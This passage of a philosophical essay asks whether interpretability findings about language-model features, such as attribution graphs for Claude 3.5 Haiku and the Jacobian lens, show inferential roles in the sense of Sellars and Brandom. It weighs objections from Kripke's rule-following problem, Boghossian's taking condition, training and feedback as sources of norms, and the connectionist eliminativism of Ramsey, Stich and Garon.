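Addition is a useful second case because nobody disputes which inferences are correct. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum and another computes its last digit. Ameisen and colleagues found a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates features for "a sum ending in 5". When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92,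 because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into results as neat as the first.

The intermediate feature is there because no feature can detect *sum is 5* directly from the two numbers without mistakes. A feature's input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is more than twice its threshold. At least one of the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then also be above the threshold, so the feature is wrongly active for a sum of 4 or 6.

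Ameisen and colleagues at first thought the feature for "6 plus 9" was a feature for "sum ends in 5", because the passages that activated it most strongly continued with numbers ending in 5. The two features have different roles, since the first is a reason to conclude the second. The sum 7 + 8 should also activate the second feature but not the first.

### Entry, internal and exit moves in a graph

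Lindsey and colleagues report that most of their graphs start with features for tokens or other simple properties of the input and end with features for particular output tokens. The features in between are usually more abstract. Sellars's three kinds of move fit this arrangement quite well, though matching them up applies his theory to something he never discussed:

| Sellars's move | In the Dallas graph |
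|---|---|
| Entry | The token "Dallas" activates *Dallas* |
| Internal | *Dallas* activates *Texas*; *Texas* and *say a capital* activate *say Austin* |
| Exit | *say Austin* makes the token "Austin" more likely |

The shorter route contains almost no internal moves. A network that had only this route would resemble the parrot that says "red", since it would answer correctly without using anything about Texas. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both routes, and this kind of duplication is common. So whether the model *infers* that the capital is Austin may not have a yes-or-no answer, even for one prompt.

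The graphs are less good at showing incompatibility, which Sellars thought mattered more than the moves speakers actually make. They do contain some negative edges. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for instance, basketball features promote "basketball" and inhibit "football". But a graph displays only active features, so it omits any feature that another has completely suppressed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default but suppressed by features for a familiar name. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, so they needed a guess about what to compare.

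One might hope to read exclusions from the weights, which are the same for every prompt. The difficulty is that many large weights connect features that never occur together, and these weights never affect what the network does. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the weight *V* from feature *i* to feature *j* by a measure of how often the two are active together:

adjusted weight = *V* × E[*aᵢaⱼ*] / E[*aⱼ*]

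Here *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the features' activations and E is the average over many passages. The adjustment makes the connections much easier to interpret, but it hides perfect exclusions. If *French* always turns off *English*, at least one of the two activations is zero on every passage, so their product and the adjusted weight are also zero, however strongly *French* suppresses *English*. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment handles inhibition badly. This is a serious gap for an inferentialist, because the adjustment removes the relations that make *French* more than a label.

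A graph for one prompt also shows only part of a feature's role. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. Its connection with law had no effect on the Dallas prompt, but it could matter a great deal on another. Describing the role more fully would require graphs for many prompts, and the features in those graphs would still depend on which dictionary of features the researchers had trained.

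### How much the graphs leave unexplained

The replacement model is only an approximation, and Ameisen and colleagues used several measures to assess its quality. Some of their figures come from a small experimental model with 18 layers.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the uncorrected replacement chose the same next token as the 18-layer model | 50% |
| Average error in predicting the MLP outputs of the 18-layer model | 11.5% |
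| The same error for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing it | 0.72 |
| Similarity between predicted and actual effects of a change, one layer later (1 means the same direction) | about 0.8 |

The 50% figure may understate how well the replacement works, since the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The similarity of 0.8 is less reassuring than it looks, because the discrepancies grow from layer to layer. The predictions are least reliable for chains of several steps, which matter most to an inferentialist.

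Error nodes represent what the features do not capture. They affect other nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace a path back through them. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, almost every node for the scrambled text was an error node, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

Freezing attention hides another part of the process. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

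Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does. Some of the tests were less demanding than they appear, because when the researchers change a feature, they hold the network fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects before that layer match the graph. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's outputs, such as "Sacramento". They chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe on the website Neuronpedia.

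### Descriptions from outputs

Circuit tracing is slow, and interpreting one graph takes considerable effort. An easier way to learn something about a feature's consequences is to look only at its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared three ways of describing features, using just over 12,000 features from four models. Two familiar methods use the passages that activate a feature most strongly and the tokens that best match its direction. The third is the only one that intervenes in the network. It increases the feature's activation on 32 random prompts and gives a language model the tokens whose scores change most.

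They then tested how well each description predicted the feature's effects. They raised the feature's activation to four different strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", which gave 12 short texts. They did the same for two randomly chosen features. Another language model read the description and all three sets of texts and had to pick the set that the described feature had produced. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

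Descriptions from passages were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and descriptions from outputs were better at predicting its effects. The differences were often as large as 15% to 30%. For single units in a version of Llama 3.1, passage descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for descriptions from matching tokens. Output descriptions also helped the researchers find the other half of the role, the activating inputs, for some "dead" features that no known text had activated.

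But like the output score of Arad and colleagues, this test can miss consequences. A feature described as "war" passes if it makes the model write about war, but might well fail if it leads the model to conclude that food prices will rise. Applying the output measure strictly would require a judge who looked for consequences.

### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for states that affect what a model would say in many different situations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each entry of one vector changes when we slightly change each entry of another. For each layer, they computed the Jacobian from the residual stream at that layer to the final vector for the same token and every later one, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. If **h**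 is the activation vector at a layer and *J* is the average for that layer, the lens is:

lens(**h**) = softmax(*W*ᵤ · norm(*J***h**))

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W*ᵤ is the model's own matrix for scoring possible tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are the ones this state makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

Averaging over prompts separates what a state represents from what the model is doing with it on a particular prompt. Suppose a state raises the score of "France" by 3 on each of six prompts, and raises the score of "Paris" by 6 on the one prompt that asks for a capital but leaves it unchanged on the other five. "Paris" would come first on that one prompt, but the average increase is 3 for "France" and 1 for "Paris", so the lens labels the state *France*.

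When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to introspect while counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues call the states that combine a few of these word directions the "J-space". They compare it with the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that information in the human brain becomes conscious when many separate processes can use it. Their comparison is about function, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

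Anthropic used the lens to select these states for only one property, the model's readiness to put them into words, and then found that the model also uses them in reasoning and can apply them to different tasks. This result is important for inferentialism because it shows that states identified by their exit moves have internal moves as well. In Anthropic's example, once *France* is present in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. *France* thus has different consequences depending on what accompanies it, as one would expect of a premise.

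When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. If only the states inside it combine this flexibly, inferential role semantics may suit a small group of representations much better than the rest. The surviving automatic inferences are a reason not to exclude the rest altogether.

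A training experiment connects this with Brandom's idea that a speaker should be able to answer a challenge. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement. The answers the model would give if challenged therefore seem to share representations with its unchallenged behaviour.

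The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, apart from some extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word. Dehaene and Naccache comment on the work as neuroscientists in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They mention that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is not entirely independent of it.

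### Features and propositions

For Brandom, only something like a claim, such as "Dallas is in Texas," can be a premise. Nothing follows from "Texas" by itself, but researchers usually label features with concepts like *Texas*, not claims.

David Chalmers made this distinction central to a proposal he calls propositional interpretability (2025). Tsvetkov explains in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* that most current research identifies the concepts in a network, while Chalmers wants to find its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be. A proposition combines concepts in a structure, which distinguishes *three is greater than two* from *two is greater than three*. The attitude also matters, because a network that believes something dangerous has happened needs a very different response from one that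 wants it to happen.

Chalmers cites a network trained to play the board game Othello as evidence that networks represent propositions, in this case propositions about the board. The network was trained only on sequences of moves, but researchers recovered the state of each square with high accuracy by using probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's activations as input. Tsvetkov objects that the network may contain enough information to work out whether a square is black without representing *this square is black*. It might represent squares and colours separately, and the probe might combine them. Interventions are better evidence than probes here because they can show how the network itself uses information about squares and colours.

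The same doubt applies to the Dallas graph. The active Texas features could amount to the claim *the state in question is Texas* or just to the concept *Texas*. The prompt involves only one state, so the concept is enough to produce the right answer. If the prompt were "Ann lives in Dallas and Ben lives in Oakland. The capital of Ann's state is", features for Texas and California would presumably both be active. A list of active features alone would not determine whether the answer should be "Austin" or "Sacramento", so to answer reliably, a network has to connect Ann with Texas and Ben with California.

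The network could do this by keeping Texas features active on the tokens about Ann and California features on the tokens about Ben, and using attention to retrieve the right ones. In that case, the claim would consist of a feature, its position and a way of looking it up. Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they would not show how the lookup works. Ameisen and colleagues consider a related possibility for the question about the war, where the model may mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together. Lovering and Pavlick's tests can't settle this either, because their invented classes are simple combinations, such as *horizontal* and *oval* and *fuzzy*, in which order makes no difference.

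If features turn out not to express whole claims on their own, an inferentialist could still say that they get their meaning indirectly, as words do on Brandom's account. The *Texas* feature would then mean what it does because swapping it for *California* changes which answers follow. Inferential role would belong first to the larger states that can serve as premises, so researchers would have to identify those states before they could say exactly what any feature contributes.

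### Training a network on the roles of sentences

Blouw and Eliasmith (2018), in *Using Neural Networks to Generate Inferential Roles for Natural Language*, started with whole sentences and trained a network on the inferences between them, citing both Sellars and Brandom. In their example, someone who understands "The dancers parade down the street" knows that the dancers are outside and are not standing still.

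Their system uses an encoder to combine the vectors for the words in a sentence into a single vector, following the sentence's grammatical structure. A decoder then runs a similar process in reverse to produce a new sentence that should follow from the first. Changing the grammatical structure used in the decoder gives a different conclusion from the same vector. The training data came from a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. People wrote these by reading an image caption and adding captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the same image. Blouw and Eliasmith kept pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, removed long or misspelled sentences, and trained the network on 106,246 pairs.

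Most sentences in the training set came with only one conclusion, so the network had to learn the rest of a sentence's role from other sentences. For example, the training data paired a sentence about officers in a golf cart with the conclusion "Two people in a golf cart". The network also gave high probabilities to words describing the officers as uniformed and to words placing them on a course, though neither idea was in that conclusion. More often, though, it produced sentences that meant roughly the same as the input.

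The roles the network learned were also incomplete because Blouw and Eliasmith chose to leave out pairs of sentences that contradict each other, such as a child reaching for a plane's propeller and a child playing with a ball. The network therefore learned some of what follows from a sentence but nothing directly about what the sentence rules out. Because the decoder works from the vector for the whole sentence, the experiment links a distributed pattern to its inferential consequences but does not show what any single unit or direction within that pattern means.

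## Whether causal steps between features count as inferences

When researchers suppressed the *Dallas* features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the *Texas* features weakened. This shows that one state of the network causes another, but an inferentialist also needs *Texas* to follow from *Dallas*. A well-known philosophical argument implies that evidence about causes could never establish this. Philosophers have aimed it at theories about people and their words, but it applies to features with little change:

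1. An inference can be correct or incorrect.
2. A causal step just happens, and its happening does not make it correct.
3. A system's dispositions, meaning everything it does or would do in various circumstances, include its mistakes, so they cannot define what is correct.
4. Therefore a causal role is not an inferential role, however completely researchers describe it.

The first premise is easy to accept, since a gambler who expects tails after five heads has reasoned badly. The second is also plausible, because iron rusting in damp air is not a mistake. Most of the dispute is about the third.

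### Kripke's sceptic

The best-known argument for the third premise comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the answer should have been 5. Kripke admits that the suggestion is crazy, but every sum the person had done before fits both functions, so some other fact has to rule out quus.

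One candidate is the person's disposition to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three problems with it:

- **Finitude.** Most numbers are too large for any brain to add. A version of quus that departs from addition only for those numbers fits all of a person's dispositions.
- **Error.** Smith regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means by "plus", then 28 is correct.
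- **Normativity.** A disposition determines what Smith will answer, but what Smith means by "plus" seems to determine what Smith should answer.

The same problems arise for a step between two features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates features for "a sum ending in 5". Suppose this step failed for numbers longer than 12 digits. We could say that the network follows the rules of addition and makes mistakes with long numbers, or that it follows a different rule with an exception for long numbers. Recordings and interventions would give the same results under either description.

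In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested models that were almost perfect at adding numbers of the lengths they had trained on. On longer numbers, accuracy collapsed. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, but they did not eliminate the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that success on a finite set of examples does not show that a model has acquired a rule, and that a real rule-follower would get worse only gradually. This is a useful warning about benchmarks, but Kripke's argument does not depend on such failures and applies equally to someone who never gets a sum wrong.

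We also can't tell that a machine has failed just by examining it. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), a chapter on Kripke's criticism of functionalism, points out that a machine has broken down only relative to the function we take it to compute. If it computes some other function, the supposed breakdown may be part of its normal operation.

Brandom makes a related case in *Making It Explicit*. He uses "regularism" for the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. Any finite record of behaviour fits many regularities, so whatever someone does next will continue one and break another. To call it a mistake, we have to choose which regularity they ought to continue. The opposite view, "regulism", says that following a rule means consulting a stated rule. This fails because applying the stated rule correctly would require a further rule. Brandom concludes that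 norms are implicit in people's practice of treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect, a practice that features do not have.

### Does a reasoner have to take the premises to support the conclusion?

Paul Boghossian's account of inference in *What is inference?* (2012) seems to exclude features for a different reason, which is that he limits his topic to reasoning a person does consciously and voluntarily, even if quickly. In his example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, and knows that the streets are wet if it rained. This person concludes that the streets are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. Boghossian leaves out automatic processes below that level, such as detecting that one object is farther away than another. Steps between features would presumably belong with these processes, but he doesn't argue that such processes can't be inferences in some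 broader sense.

His taking condition goes further. It requires a thinker who infers to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. This distinguishes inference from one belief merely causing another. Suppose the thought of rain always makes Jill believe that she has a dentist's appointment, because it once rained on the way there. She doesn't take the rain to support this belief, so she hasn't inferred it.

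The condition may lead to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose that taking the premises to support the conclusion means having a further belief, that "it rained" and "if it rained, the streets are wet" together support "the streets are wet". The thinker now has three beliefs to reason from, and apparently needs a fourth, that these three support the conclusion. This repeats without end, so the thinker never reaches the conclusion. A network would face the same regress if every step needed a feature representing it as a good one. A feature for "*Dallas* supports *Texas*" would affect *Texas* only through its own weights, and that step would need another such feature. So in both people and networks, some steps have to occur without being represented as good.

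In later work, Boghossian himself observes that the rain inference does not seem to involve a taking state, though an adult could form one. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that a person can infer without representing the premises as supporting the conclusion. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) also rejects the condition and proposes a different test for theories of inference, which is whether they can explain why it is odd to draw a conclusion while judging that it does not follow. This is a relative of Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

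A language model can write "The streets are wet, although that doesn't follow", so we could at least look for this oddity in its output. A single feature, however, makes no judgments that could conflict with its effects. The taking condition is too controversial to rule out inferences between features by itself, but even its critics are discussing inferences that a person makes.

### Training as the standard

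One reply to the normativity objection is that a network's standard of correctness comes from its training. During pretraining, a language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. The model can therefore do badly by a standard that does not depend on its own dispositions.

Training loss is a standard for predicting text, so a step from *Australia* to *Canberra* can be a correct inference but a bad prediction. If a student's essay says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model that gives "Canberra" a high probability at that point has a higher loss than one that gives "Sydney" a high probability.

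The standard is less direct for a single feature. Training calculates how a small change in each internal value would have changed the loss, so in one sense a feature can be too strong or too weak on a passage. But whether it is too strong or too weak depends on the rest of the network. If one feature overestimates a quantity by 2 and a later step subtracts 2 too much, the errors cancel, and correcting only one of them makes the output worse.

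The task also leaves open what the internal steps should be. In addition modulo 12, as on a clock face, 8 + 7 = 3. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how small transformers learned such sums by treating numbers as rotations. Here 8 is a turn of 240 degrees and 7 a turn of 210. The total, 450 degrees, points the same way as 90 degrees, which is 3. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could lead it to learn a quite different algorithm, or several in parallel, from the same training set. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm lies behind such solutions. Even so, a correct answer to 8 + 7 would not determine which feature ought to be active halfway through.

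A later stage of training has more in common with the social practices that Brandom describes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score *r*. Its loss on each pair is:

loss = −ln σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(other)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

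The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 and the other 0, and about 2.13 if the scores are reversed. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, compare negative feedback with the sanctions a community uses to enforce its norms.

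This comparison works best for whole answers, because people judge whole answers. A model that reached "Austin" through a memorised link from Dallas would receive the same score as one that first identified the state. Feedback changes the weights between features, but no one has assessed the steps those weights produce.

### Behaviour that exists because it fits a pattern

Sellars proposed a middle case between obeying a rule and merely happening to conform to it, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. When a honeybee dances to indicate where the flowers are, each turn occurs because it belongs to a pattern that natural selection favoured for helping colonies survive, though the bee does not follow a rule about dancing. A child's early use of "red" is similar, except that the parents' training takes the place of natural selection.

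A network's training has some of the same structure, although Sellars did not discuss such networks. If the weights connecting *Dallas* with *Texas* lowered the loss, the step from *Dallas* to *Texas* may exist because it fits the patterns in the training text, even though nothing in the network represents a rule for it. To look for evidence of this in a particular case, researchers could save copies of the network throughout training, check whether its predictions about Texas improved as the connection formed, and see whether removing the connection made them worse. A step that formed as a by-product of something else would fail these tests.

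The network still differs from the child in an important way, because the child's parents understand the rule for "red" and a training algorithm understands nothing. The people who wrote the training text did follow rules for using words like "Dallas" and "Texas", and the model's sentences have patterns derived from their writing. Features are further removed from those rules, since neither the writers nor the engineers had a rule about what should happen in a middle layer. A step between features might be one that ought to occur only in the sense that a heart valve ought to close, because the rest of the system depends on it. If so, a failure of that step would be a malfunction rather than bad reasoning.

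### Norms from the interpreters

Perhaps the norms could come from the people who use the network. People who use a language model treat what it writes as true or false, ask it for reasons and complain when it contradicts itself. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that all the norms in such exchanges lie on the human side. The model produces text, but people enforce the standards, bear the responsibility and decide whether an answer counts as a reason.

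Kripke's own solution also depends on a community, which treats an answer as correct if it survives correction by other members. Barman and colleagues object that this helps a model less than a speaker, because a community keeps correcting its speakers, while a benchmark only records past judgments about fixed cases. The objection is fair for benchmarks, but users who argue with a chatbot do something closer to ongoing correction.

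The researchers who label features are their interpreters. Once they have labelled one group of features *Dallas* and another *Texas*, they can call the causal step between the two correct, because Dallas is in Texas. This is a problem for the strong thesis that role determines meaning, because that thesis requires the label to come from the role. If the researchers use the label to decide which steps belong to the role, they have assumed the meaning they wanted to explain.

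Researchers also don't treat their interpretations of a network as norms it should follow. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out axioms for judging a proposed account of a network. The account must match the network's outputs, and each of its steps must come as close as possible to what the corresponding internal components compute. An account can therefore predict every output and still be wrong about a part of the network. Under these axioms, a disagreement between the account and the network is a fault in the account. If the account were a norm, the network would be at fault, just as Smith is at fault, and not arithmetic, if he answers 28 to 19 + 19.

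### Doing without norms

The causal version of role semantics does not require norms. On this view, inferential roles need not consist of correct steps, so the argument's conclusion would not be an objection to it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke set two conditions for any answer to the sceptic. Whatever gives a word its meaning must determine which uses of it are correct, and most philosophers accept this. On a common reading, it must also account for an obligation to use the word correctly, but many philosophers deny that meaning creates this obligation. If they are right, a causal theorist can ignore the "should" in Kripke's normativity problem, but still has to explain how some uses of a state can fail to fit its meaning.

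One common proposal is to count only what a system does under normal conditions. These might exclude exhaustion and drunkenness for a person, and steering at extreme strengths for a feature. But Smith can be wide awake and still forget to carry. To exclude every such case, the description of normal conditions seems to need to include that Smith means addition and is adding correctly, which again assumes the answer.

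David Lewis had another suggestion, which may work better for networks than for people. He thought that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, while "quadding" means doing something different, and nothing in the person corresponds to the change. Critics reply that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which interpretation is simplest. This objection does not apply to features, which have no knowledge of their own meaning to explain. Researchers can also examine the weights to see whether a different mechanism takes over for long numbers. If the same mechanism operates throughout and its output only becomes too imprecise, that would favour "addition with mistakes" over "a rule with an exception". However, Boghossian doubts that any notion of naturalness applies to mathematical functions in the way Lewis needs.

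Of the four replies, the causal one allows an individual feature the most meaning, because researchers can investigate the feature's role without deciding what it ought to do. But it may also make some apparent errors part of that meaning, such as the step from French text to an author who lives in France.

### The debate about language models

Philosophers who apply inferentialism to language models have mostly asked whether a model can be a speaker. Arai and Tsugawa think inferentialism suits language models better than truth-conditional theories or the theory that a word's meaning is its distribution across contexts. Their main reason is that models learn from patterns of use to go from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit", without a logical rule or a hidden premise, which is how Sellars described material inference. They also argue that a model trained only on text has no direct access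 to the world. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably learn to output the replacement. They therefore favour a consensus theory of truth for chatbots, based on the chatbots' interactions with people.

The apple example also raises a difficulty for their proposal, because if everyone giving feedback rewarded "Apples are rainbow-colored", a consensus theory would seem to make that answer correct even though apples hadn't changed colour. Brandom tries to avoid this result by distinguishing what people treat as correct from what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa try to reconcile the norms with a purely physical account by suggesting that what counts as a norm for participants in a practice may look like a disposition from outside, but Kripke's sceptic would still ask which norm the disposition amounts to.

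Arai and Tsugawa also briefly discuss attention heads, some of which copy earlier tokens while others suppress them. They suggest that such heads may help explain normativity without reducing it to dispositions. It is hard to see how, since suppressing a token is a causal process and does not amount to treating the token as a mistake. They also acknowledge that inferentialism starts from discrete propositions while a network processes continuous vectors, and they do not resolve this conflict.

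Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, takes the opposite view of feedback. He argues that people who correct a child treat the child as having made a commitment and as answerable for it, whereas training a model only adjusts its statistics. He concludes that the model conforms to patterns of inference without following the norms behind them. He calls its apparent assertions "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions but no one takes on the commitments. Fenoglio agrees that models lack the standing to make commitments and adds that no behavioural test could show that they have it, because it consists in a position within a practice. He leaves open whether future institutions might give artificial systems such a position.

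In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) questioned Claude Sonnet about its answer on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. When Muhammad stipulated evidence against one of the answer's premises, the model remained coherent and could discuss revising its position, but did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing claims. This was one answer from one model, and Muhammad draws only a modest conclusion. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. On this view, models already take part in linguistic practice by adjusting to corrections, although no one can hold them accountable for commitments. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* rejects even this limited view, as well as the defence that a model's words could get their meaning from conceptual roles.

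These arguments don't settle whether a step from *Dallas* to *Texas* is an inference. If Arai and Tsugawa are right, a model's sentences can have inferential roles while its features are only part of the mechanism that produces those sentences. Even if Sambrotta is right that the model does not reason, its features may still have the causal roles that Block's kind of theory requires.

### Picturing without signifying

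Sellars gave internal states some content without treating them as moves in reasoning. In *Being and Being Known* (1960), he distinguished signifying from picturing. "Rot" signifies red because it has the role in German that "red" has in English, and that role depends on norms. Picturing is a relation between two arrangements of things in nature. A map pictures a coastline because its marks correspond systematically to parts of the coast. Sellars imagined a robot that records what it detects and uses the records to guide its movements. Its records come to picture its surroundings through ordinary cause and effect.

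Features might picture without signifying, in Sellars's terms. The step from *Dallas* to *Texas* would then correspond to a fact about where Dallas is, without being a reason for anything. *Representation in large language models* (2025) starts from a similar idea, describing representations as internal proxies that stand in for features of the environment and that a system processes to work out what to do. Huw Price draws a distinction close to Sellars's, between e-representations, which track something in the environment, and i-representations, which have a role in reasoning. Leighton applies Price's distinction to language models.

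This option leaves room for error, because a picture can be inaccurate. A network with a connection from *Sydney* to *capital of Australia* pictures Australia inaccurately, whether or not it ought to have pictured it correctly. But this makes content come from correspondence with the world, which the strong thesis denies. It also brings back the problem of the two triangles. Any pattern of features corresponds to many patterns of things, so a defender of picturing has to say which correspondence counts. A feature's causal role might help select one, in which case the role would be either evidence of the content or part of what determines it.

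### Telling inference from association

Even if none of the replies is decisive, some causal steps resemble inference much more than others. Checking whether a step still occurs in new combinations and whether a defeating premise blocks it can help separate these steps from mere association.

Modular addition gives a simple example of the first. A network that has memorised that 8 + 7 = 3 has no basis for answering a sum it has never seen. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, networks trained on such sums first fitted only their training examples, then suddenly generalised to new ones after many more training steps. Swapping *California* for *Texas* in the Dallas experiment gives weaker evidence of the same kind, because the model had certainly seen California's capital before.

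The second question needs an inference that has exceptions. Suppose a feature for French text activates a feature for *the writer knows French*. The two accounts predict different results for the second feature:

| What the passage says | Simple association | A step that behaves like an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The letter is in French | Active | Active |
| It is in French, on a subject that never appeared with French in training | Perhaps inactive | Active |
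| It is in French, on blue paper | Active | Active |
| It is in French, but a program translated it | Active | Inactive |
| A program translated it into French, and the writer then corrected the grammar | Active | Active |

The last row matters because a further premise can defeat a defeater. A network that had only learned to turn off the second feature at the word "translated" would get this case wrong.

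A more complicated association could still pass, because training text contains many remarks about translation programs. Researchers could make this less likely by inventing the defeater. The prompt might define a "dorvel" as a device that translates letters for people who know no French, and then say that the writer used one. Training could not have linked that word with ignorance of French, so the model would have to use the definition. Researchers would also have to use interventions to confirm that the French feature causes the effect, since both features might respond to something else in the prompt.

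Passing the test would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who could always find a strange rule that fits every case tested so far. But it would still distinguish the step from Jill's thought about the dentist, which might occur to her even if she were reminded that she has no appointment.

Inferences without exceptions need a different second test. For example, the step from *penguin* to *bird* should still occur whatever premises are added. If the *bird* feature became inactive when the passage mentioned that penguins swim well, the step would look more like an association with typical birds than an inference.

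## What can carry a role when a representation is spread across units

To test whether an inference has exceptions, researchers have to turn one feature on or off while holding the rest of the network fixed. Anything with a role in reasoning must be able to take part in one piece of reasoning and be absent from another. A network that stores everything it has learned in the same units and weights might contain nothing that can do this.

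### An argument that distributed networks have no beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, made this case about beliefs. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls it the most widely debated argument from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs.

They start with how people ordinarily think about beliefs. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used. On this ordinary view, beliefs have meanings, cause other beliefs and actions,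 and are "functionally discrete", so a person can gain, lose or use one without the others.

Ramsey and colleagues then built Network A, which has 16 input units, one output unit and four hidden units between them. The input for a sentence is a string of ones and zeros, such as 11000011 00001111 for "Dogs have fur". They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for two sentences it had not seen in training, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Network B had the same training plus one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". The argument runs as follows:

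1. Beliefs, if there are any, are functionally discrete, and people who share a belief form a real psychological kind.
2. In Network A, each weight helps with many sentences and each sentence depends on many weights. No part of the network is its representation that dogs have fur, so it makes no sense to ask whether that representation was at work when the network answered a question about cats.
3. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, but their weights differ throughout. Nothing that a connectionist theory can describe is common to all the networks that store it.
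4. So if human memory works like these networks, it contains no beliefs.

The last step requires more than a mistake in the ordinary view. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets exist. Caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat consisted of, does not exist, because nothing in the later theory is enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would turn out to be like caloric, though they admit that such comparisons involve judgment. Their conclusion is also conditional on human memory working this way, and they take no position on whether it does.

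The argument is compatible with the content of one belief depending on many others. Ramsey and colleagues accept that nobody could believe the keys are in the refrigerator without knowing a good deal about keys and refrigerators. An inferentialist can therefore accept their first premise, and probably has to, since relations such as *follows from* hold between separate things.

### Discreteness at a higher level

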